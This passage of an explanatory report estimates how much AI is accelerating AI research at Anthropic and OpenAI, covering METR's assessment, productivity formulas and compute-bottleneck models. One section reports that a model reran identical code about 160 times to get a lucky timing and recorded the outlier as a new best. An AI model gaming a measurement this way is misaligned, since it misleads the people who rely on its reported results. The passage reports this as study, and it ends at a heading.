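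This exceeds the Amdahl's law limit of 2 because that law assumes a fixed mix of tasks. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, extra code always adds some output, though less and less. Each doubling of the code alone raises output by 41%. With a fixed mix, researchers who moved all their coding time to other work could at most double that work, so they would need at most twice as much code, and an eightfold increase means that the mix has changed.

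The result depends heavily on *β*, the share of research time spent on coding. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median answer from people he asked. The uplift would be 1.87 at 30% and 4.29 at 70%. It would exceed 2 only if *β* were more than a third.

### Why the elasticity of substitution matters little

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 0 means a fixed mix, 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas formula, and higher values mean that researchers can easily use code in place of other work. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa tried a range. If researchers divide their time in the best way, the uplift *U* is

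*U* = (*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *β*)^(1/(*σ* − 1))

where *g* is how many times more code a researcher writes per hour. The total increase in code is *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1), which has to equal 8. For each elasticity, this determines both *g* and the uplift.

| Elasticity of substitution | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
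| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code can replace other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code in so little time, they must code extremely fast, which leaves them much more time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same output.

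The two effects nearly balance by coincidence, because the 8-fold rise in code output is close to the factor at which they cancel almost exactly, *e*² (about 7.4). If output had risen 20-fold, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would imply uplifts of 3.4 and 6.0.

Kwa also uses the table to rule out low elasticities. Anthropic's staff probably don't write code 23 times as fast as before, and they probably spend more than 17% of their time on it, so the elasticity should be at least 0.5. But this assumes that people divide their time well. Someone who believes that thinking and experiments strictly limit research could instead conclude that much of the new code isn't needed.

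### Discounts for less useful code

When half of research time is spent on coding, an uplift of 2 requires a fourfold increase in useful code (4^0.5 = 2). The uplift would therefore still be 2 if the eightfold figure were twice the true increase.

The first correction is for uneven speedups, since AI probably helps more with routine code than with code where mistakes matter more. Kwa assumed, for example, that if AI makes work on routine code 27 times as fast, it makes work on important code only 3 times as fast. Since research needs both kinds, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the original code was routine.

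AI also tends to use more lines of code for the same job. For ten developers in the 2025 trial, finished work contained about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 gives a real increase of about 4.4-fold. Accounting for both this and the uneven speedups lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa doubts that wordier AI-written code explains more than a factor of two of the increase in output. Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier, so most of the later increase probably came from people getting more work done.

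Some of the extra code does things that nobody would have bothered with before. At METR, people have diagrammed how a project's tasks depend on one another and redone a project's whole statistical analysis for a single check. If a researcher chooses to spend an hour on a tool that would take 25 hours by hand, the tool should be worth at least an hour of ordinary coding, or 4% of the value of 25 hours. The formula already includes a loss of value for extra code, so a further discount is justified only if the actual loss is larger.

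This argument also assumes that researchers divide their time well, and they may not. Writing code with AI can be more fun than other work, and company policy or convenience may encourage it. Developers in the 2025 trial could work without AI but usually used it, even though it slowed them down. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as AI gets faster. Anthropic's count also covers everyone who contributes code, so some of the increase may have gone into products rather than research.

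Other adjustments raise the estimate. If AI makes everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast, the simple formula gives 3.22 instead of 2.83. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, and Kwa considers a value below 2 unlikely.

Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, a lead author on the 2025 trial. He thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to drawing so strong a conclusion from one measure. Rush points out that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold. The simple formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

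### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about AI's abilities, but the early surveys were mainly meant to find out whether a model could replace a researcher. For its February 2026 risk report, the company surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five employees initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them, then reported that nobody believed the model met that threshold.

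METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the survey and how Anthropic used it. The lowest available answer covered every probability below 50%, so it could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. The survey's introduction told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Contacting only the people who had given worrying answers could also have biased the result. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, as METR noted in its original review.

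METR agreed with Anthropic that the model posed very little risk of automating research, but it relied on other evidence. It also pointed out that asking whether an AI could replace a researcher, however well the question is worded, can miss large speedups. An AI that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results could speed up progress enormously yet be unable to replace a researcher, because people would still choose the direction.

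In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic considers a large gain plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

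Dividing the answers by 1.5, the factor from the 2025 trial, would give an uplift of about 2.7. But that factor came from different people using much weaker models on code they knew unusually well, so it is only a rough guide to how wrong such answers can be.

### What "4 times more productive" could mean

Ryan Greenblatt argued against taking the 4x figure literally in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026). Taken literally, the figure would mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee, working without AI, do four hours of work in each hour, at everything from coding to meetings. Greenblatt calls this "serial labor acceleration", which is close to what researcher uplift means here.

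Staff might have meant something weaker than that AI makes them four times as fast. They might have meant that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which Greenblatt considers much less valuable. Or they might have meant that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, even though nobody would have done all of it by hand.

Suppose a researcher works a 40-hour week, spending 30 hours on tasks that AI doesn't affect and 10 hours directing agents. The agents do work that would have taken 130 hours by hand. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 160 hours, so the researcher could truthfully report a fourfold speedup. But if the agents' work is worth only 20 hours of the researcher's normal work, the week is worth 50 normal hours and the uplift is 1.25.

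Greenblatt's own estimate, which he holds with low confidence, is an uplift of about 1.55 for technical staff as a whole and 1.75 for research engineering. He thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question carefully would also say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift of 1.55 if useful code has risen only about 2.4-fold, which is almost the same as Rush's figure. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of the new code is useful, and Anthropic could study that by examining samples of it.

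If Greenblatt came to believe that the uplift was 4, his median estimate of the time until AI can fully automate coding would fall from four years to about 1.3, mostly because he would conclude that current models are more capable than he had thought.

Greenblatt also questions how Anthropic estimates the effect of productivity gains on overall progress. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity uplift, about ten times what its staff reported. Greenblatt estimates that it would take about a 5.3-fold uplift. Both figures depend on how far extra labour can make up for limited compute.

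He recommends surveying employees who understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample. A larger poll would reduce random error, but it wouldn't help if most respondents had the wrong meaning in mind.

### Engineering execution and research judgement

According to the system card, as quoted by Kwa, the speedup was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Engineering execution means carrying out a plan by writing the code, running the experiments and making them work. Mythos Preview was very good at this when the goal was clear. In one of Anthropic's tests, it made the code for training a small model run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the same code run 4 times as fast.

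The model did worse when it had to judge evidence. After one attempt to make a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. Another time, a user asked a technical question that one quick test could have answered. The model gave two confident, contradictory explanations before the user told it to run the test. In a survey of 18 staff, respondents listed research taste, checking its own work and managing ambiguous week-long tasks among the model's main weaknesses.

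People can also mistake good execution for good judgement. In the first weeks of using the model, Anthropic's staff made several claims that it had independently produced a major research contribution. The company investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

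In a test by an outside partner, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to reach and test the same four. But Mythos Preview judged the quality of its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These faults and the time limit kept it from finding the fifth.

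Agents can also choose experiments well when people have defined success. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

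Faster execution also creates more work for the people who make decisions. Anthropic reports that reviewing code has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

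## The pace of progress inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Researchers who get more done don't necessarily improve their company's models any faster, because their experiments may have to wait for GPUs and many of the extra ideas may fail. Measuring a whole laboratory's R&D speedup therefore requires tracking how quickly its models improve. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. OpenAI's published data also show an acceleration, though on a different measure.

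### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated from 12 August to 29 October whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

METR's sources included benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute and efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, according to a list quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also read internal documents about research AI had done autonomously, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met with METR often and did some of the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as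 Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

### Measuring a change of pace

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability *θ* and each benchmark a difficulty *b*. In its standard form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

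1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

To detect an acceleration, analysts plot the scores over time and fit two straight lines that meet at a break. The ratio of the slopes measures the change in pace. With the break in October 2025, METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after the break as before it (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

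Unreleased models had a large effect on this estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. To compare released and unreleased models, METR dated each one by when most Anthropic employees could first use it. Before METR added the newest models, the estimate was 1.7, a figure Anthropic had given in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed.

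METR's overall conclusion is less precise than the 1.9 figure. Most of its team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The team relied partly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version.

### Reasons to doubt the factor of two

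The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. If analysts assume a smaller gap in difficulty between the hardest tasks and the rest, a model gains fewer points for solving the hardest ones, and recent progress looks slower.

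The philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the apparent acceleration to the size of Mythos's training run, an objection that Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls the strongest she has seen. The run was much larger than those for earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, Ord finds an acceleration of only about 1.4 times. Suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year and then rose 19 in one year. If 5 of those points came from a jump, the other 14 imply a pace 1.4 times the old one, and the index should rise by about 14 points the following year. If the pace has really nearly doubled, the index should rise by about 19.

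The models that followed Mythos are an early test of these two predictions. According to Brinsa, their scores made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark trend was only the part of METR's analysis that readers could see, not the main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but readers can't use evidence they haven't seen to decide between 1.4 and 1.9.

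*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggested this may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or had tuned its models less closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, some of the apparent acceleration may disappear as the gap closes.

A slow starting period would also make a later acceleration look larger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score from any company began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so it was a fast period for the industry as a whole. But Anthropic's own progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could exaggerate its later acceleration.

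Finally, the index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to score, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned the index may exaggerate the real improvement. Benchmarks can also miss progress. METR observed that scores on mathematics benchmarks have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

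### Why METR credits AI

Training compute was growing before October 2025 and kept growing afterwards. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points to the index, steady growth in compute gives steady progress, and compute can increase the pace only by growing faster. If compute had grown fourfold a year and produced all of the earlier progress, it would have to grow sixteenfold a year to double the pace. METR, which had data on training compute for many parts of model development, said it was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration.

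Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have contributed to the acceleration. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 but that they can't explain why the faster pace has lasted. It estimates that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of about 2 times. The 80% estimate is subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

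One piece of public evidence for AI's role is that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR attributes much of the early acceleration to other causes, which weakens this evidence. The interviews are more informative about how AI helps. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

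Staff also gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal emoji polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls little weight because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is different from the pace of the whole company. Developers in METR's 2025 trial had also overestimated how much AI sped them up.

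### The share due to experiment compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this omission changes the conclusion. Tadepalli, an economist, accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but disputes the cause. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli had earlier checked METR's result against public data, hoping to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

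Tadepalli starts from a formula that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had used:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive. They now have *K* times as many ideas ready to test on the same GPUs, so under this formula each extra GPU is worth *K*^0.55 times as much as before. If the price of compute hasn't changed, it pays to keep adding GPUs until there are also *K* times as many. Progress then rises by

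*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

On a logarithmic scale, AI's direct help accounts for 55% of the increase and extra compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credited to AI. The table also shows what each share amounts to if the overall pace has exactly doubled.

| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI's direct help to researchers | 44% | 1.36 times |
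| More experiment compute | 36% | 1.28 times |
| Other causes | 20% | 1.15 times |

The three effects multiply to 2. AI's direct share falls below half even though the rest of METR's estimate is unchanged. If this is right, governments could slow progress considerably by limiting experiment compute, and Tadepalli favours such limits.

The assumption that compute has a constant price is probably false. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and serving customers, so each extra GPU may cost more than the last. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the split would rise from 55% to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

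Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute into experiments. If experiment compute had grown by only *K*^0.3, AI's share would be 0.55/(0.55 + 0.45 × 0.3), or 80%. That would mean the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because dividing up compute is one of the main decisions a frontier lab makes.

A larger weight on labour would also help METR's case, but a weight as high as 0.9 is hard to reconcile with company spending. Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, labour's weight should be below a half.

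The calculation still infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and lacks records of what the company used. Experiment compute was presumably already growing before October 2025, and only growth above that trend can explain an acceleration.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Without AI, Anthropic's researchers could not have used the extra compute as well, so the company would have had less reason to buy it. METR's 80% could therefore be right as the share of the acceleration that would disappear without AI help, while Tadepalli's 44% could be right as the share that would remain with AI help but no additional compute.

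### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate researcher uplift. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the hidden evidence.

The first step separates progress due to better methods from progress due to larger training runs. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). If methods supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

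The second step accounts for the compute that experiments need. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour increases, methods improve in proportion to the square root of labour. Researcher uplift must then be between 4 (2²) and 9 (3²). Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner and the remaining ones take more work.

That is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the match assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. If compute rose in step with labour, as Tadepalli expects, an uplift of only 2 to 3 times would have been enough, before allowing for harder problems. The same doubling is therefore consistent with both the uplift staff reported and a much smaller one.

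METR's result is harder to reconcile with some earlier forecasts. Anthropic had thought a doubling would require a roughly 40-fold uplift, far more than even its staff reported in October. Greenblatt's estimate of 5.3 falls within Cotra's range, but he had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong.

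### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by contributing on its own. One researcher said they had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Karpathy's overnight agent uses the same strategy on a smaller scale. Trying many ideas partly replaces the judgement needed to pick the best one in advance. But people still supply many of the ideas. Another researcher, quoted by Tadepalli, was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

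METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Staff described early signs of autonomous work in several parts of the training process, and METR expects such work to matter more soon. Rodriguez cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026 but about a quarter by August, under human supervision. An agent can carry out a whole project without choosing it, so the figure is weak evidence of who decides what to study.

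If METR is right, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while people still made the most important decisions. That would mean AI doesn't need to match the best researchers' judgement to make a large difference. But the result can't show how far this kind of help can go before good ideas become scarce.

METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no sign that a shortage of better methods, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding. The finding covers only whether progress can continue, so it would be consistent with progress staying at twice its earlier pace.

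### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and say whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

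Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable concern if the cause is a particular way of using AI that others could copy. But Anthropic, the company under assessment, decided which evidence the public would see, in the same month that it planned to go public.

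METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It has some claim to that trust because, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports, it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Even full publication would not have settled everything, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

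Outsiders can put more weight on the benchmark trend than on the 80% estimate or the claimed absence of bottlenecks, because they can compare the trend with public data, as several people have done. They have to take the other two largely on trust.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic set a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

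In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

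In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and said the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR had also accepted the February report's conclusion, even though it was based on a weak survey. By August Anthropic had better measurements, but it described them in a way that hid how close it was to the threshold.

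In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, Anthropic could meet the threshold without accepting that AI had already doubled its pace. At that point, the company said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would change.

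Tadepalli's objection also matters here. If much of the acceleration came from additional experiment compute, someone could argue that Anthropic has not met the condition that AI be the cause. That argument is weaker if AI's help made the extra compute worth buying.

### OpenAI's falling loss

METR has not published a comparable study of OpenAI. The best public evidence of OpenAI's pace is the history of pretraining loss in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). OpenAI measured how well its successive base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, predict the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

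Under ordinary scaling laws, the loss should have fallen more slowly over time, because the same percentage drop is a smaller absolute drop once the loss is low. Larger training runs are unlikely to explain the speedup. If compute had grown fourfold a year and had caused all of the earlier decline, it would now have to grow 4^7-fold, or about 16,000-fold, each year. Better methods, better data or both must account for most of the speedup.

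The sevenfold figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's factor of two, because a model's loss can fall rapidly without a similar rise in its benchmark scores. OpenAI's test also uses only one kind of text, so a model trained on more code, or on code that resembles OpenAI's, would do better on the test without improving as much at other work. This is especially concerning if the recent gains came from data. One advantage of the measure over benchmarks is that it covers only pretraining, where Cunningham and Shetty expected agents to do less well than at improving prompts.

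The loss record can't show how much of the improvement came from AI. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring a rush of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, like the one it has brought in mathematics. According to The Indian Express, the company is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

Laboratories could make such comparisons easier by publishing the same figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. The compute figures would help test Tadepalli's argument if they separated experiments from final training runs and included data from before October 2025. Anthropic has published a first set of its own figures and plans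 to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor the figures.

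## Abundant research labour with limited computing power

Anthropic's records can't show how fast its research would go with far more AI labour but no extra chips for experiments. Researchers have studied that question using interviews, economic formulas and company spending data. Their estimates for a company with hundreds of times today's labour range from less than twice to more than forty times the present pace.

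### Thirty copies, each thirty times as fast

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current and former researchers at leading AI companies considered a thought experiment. In it, 30 AI copies replace each employee at a company. The copies have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. They run on their own computing power, and compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate.

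| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Years of normal progress, and how long they would take | Implied overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 in 2; 10 in 4 to 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | 60 in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 in 0.3; 10 in 3 to 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 in 1; 10 in 1 to 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

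Forethought summarises these answers as a speedup of 2 to 20 times, far below 900. Most of the five researchers said the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of jobs was already waiting for compute. Another could list many things to improve, such as architectures, optimizers and data, but said each change would still need testing. The researchers expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time.

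They disagreed about what would happen later. One expected the easy improvements to run out, leaving little to gain without more compute. Another expected a discovery like the transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

Five people reached through existing contacts are a weak basis for a forecast, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* later estimated that full automation would initially make progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. That estimate also draws on surveys of AI researchers, so it isn't an independent check.

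### A formula with a ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the argument about compute more precisely, using the production function

*Y* = [*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

where *Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour. All three equal 1 today. The weight *a* is 0.5 if a small percentage increase in either input would currently help equally. The number *r* describes how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*).

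If *a* = 0.5 and *r* = −0.2, 900 times the labour reduces *L*^*r* to 0.257, so the bracket equals 0.5 + 0.128 = 0.628. Raising that to the power −5 gives a pace of about 10 times today's. As labour increases further, the second term approaches zero and the bracket approaches 0.5, so the pace can't exceed 32 times today's, no matter how many workers there are or how clever they are.

| *r* | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
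|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 30 | No limit |

Epoch AI used this formula to argue that AI research can't speed up very far without more compute. It had no estimate of *r* for AI research, so it cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. That corresponds to an *r* of about −0.4 and a ceiling below 6. Forethought says economists' estimates of *r* range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

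Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, is the case *r* = 0 with slightly more weight on labour than on compute. It gives a pace of 42 for 900 times the labour. The pace has no ceiling, because every doubling of labour raises it by 46%. The gap between the two formulas widens as labour grows. With a million times the labour, the pace is about 24 with *r* = −0.2 and about 2,000 with Greenblatt's formula.

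Both formulas probably overstate the effect of having 900 times today's labour. Greenblatt's labour term measures how fast people work, but thirty people working side by side achieve less than one person working thirty times as fast. A comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) suggests raising the number of workers to the power 0.4, about the harshest discount its writer had heard of. Thirty copies are then equivalent to a 3.9-fold increase in speed, and the whole workforce is equivalent to 117 times today's labour. With that figure, Greenblatt's formula gives about 14, and the one with *r* = −0.2 gives about 6. Both results fall within the interviewees' range of 2 to 20, so we can't tell from the interviews whether there is a ceiling.

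The ceiling also rises in proportion to *K*. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year. If experiment compute tripled too, the ceiling would rise from 32 to 96 times today's pace.

### What better choices add

Better choices have the same effect as extra chips. If a laboratory chooses and designs its experiments well enough to make each one twice as useful, its effective *K* is 2 and the ceiling rises from 32 to 64. With 900 times today's labour, the pace rises from 10 to about 18. Doubling the labour instead, to 1,800 times today's, would raise the pace only from 10 to about 12.

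Experimental judgement matters most when compute is scarcest. With *r* = −0.4, making each experiment count double almost doubles the pace, from 4.8 to 9.2. With *r* = 0, it raises the pace from 30 to 42. An AI with better experimental judgement can therefore raise a ceiling that an AI that only writes code faster cannot. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 over the best human attempts. If that advantage carried over to a frontier laboratory, the ceiling would rise to about 74, but TasteVal's small tasks can't show that it would.

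The interviewees disagreed about how much better experiment design would help. Two thought it would speed up the experimental part of a project by 10 to 15%, while two others expected it to make that part at least twice as fast, and perhaps four or five times as fast. One argued that competent researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another thought that a few experiments probably produce most of the value. If a tenth of experiments produced 80% of the value, for example, a laboratory that could recognise them in advance would get eight times as much value from each GPU-hour.

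These guesses were not always consistent. Researcher 5 expected no more than 20% from any improvement the interviewers listed, yet thought ten years of progress could happen in one or two.

A survey that Forethought cites gives a higher value for skill. Eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was 6 times. That speedup comes from coding skill and speed as well as judgement, so not all of it would act like extra compute.

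Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes the argument furthest. If compute limits research, it says, a company has no reason to give any of it to a digital researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's. This leaves out ways to get more from an experiment without a better idea. Several interviewees expected AI to catch subtle bugs, watch every run and stop failing ones early. One of them would count any experiment that answers a confused question as a bug, and thought that avoiding such mistakes would save a great deal.

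### What companies' spending suggests

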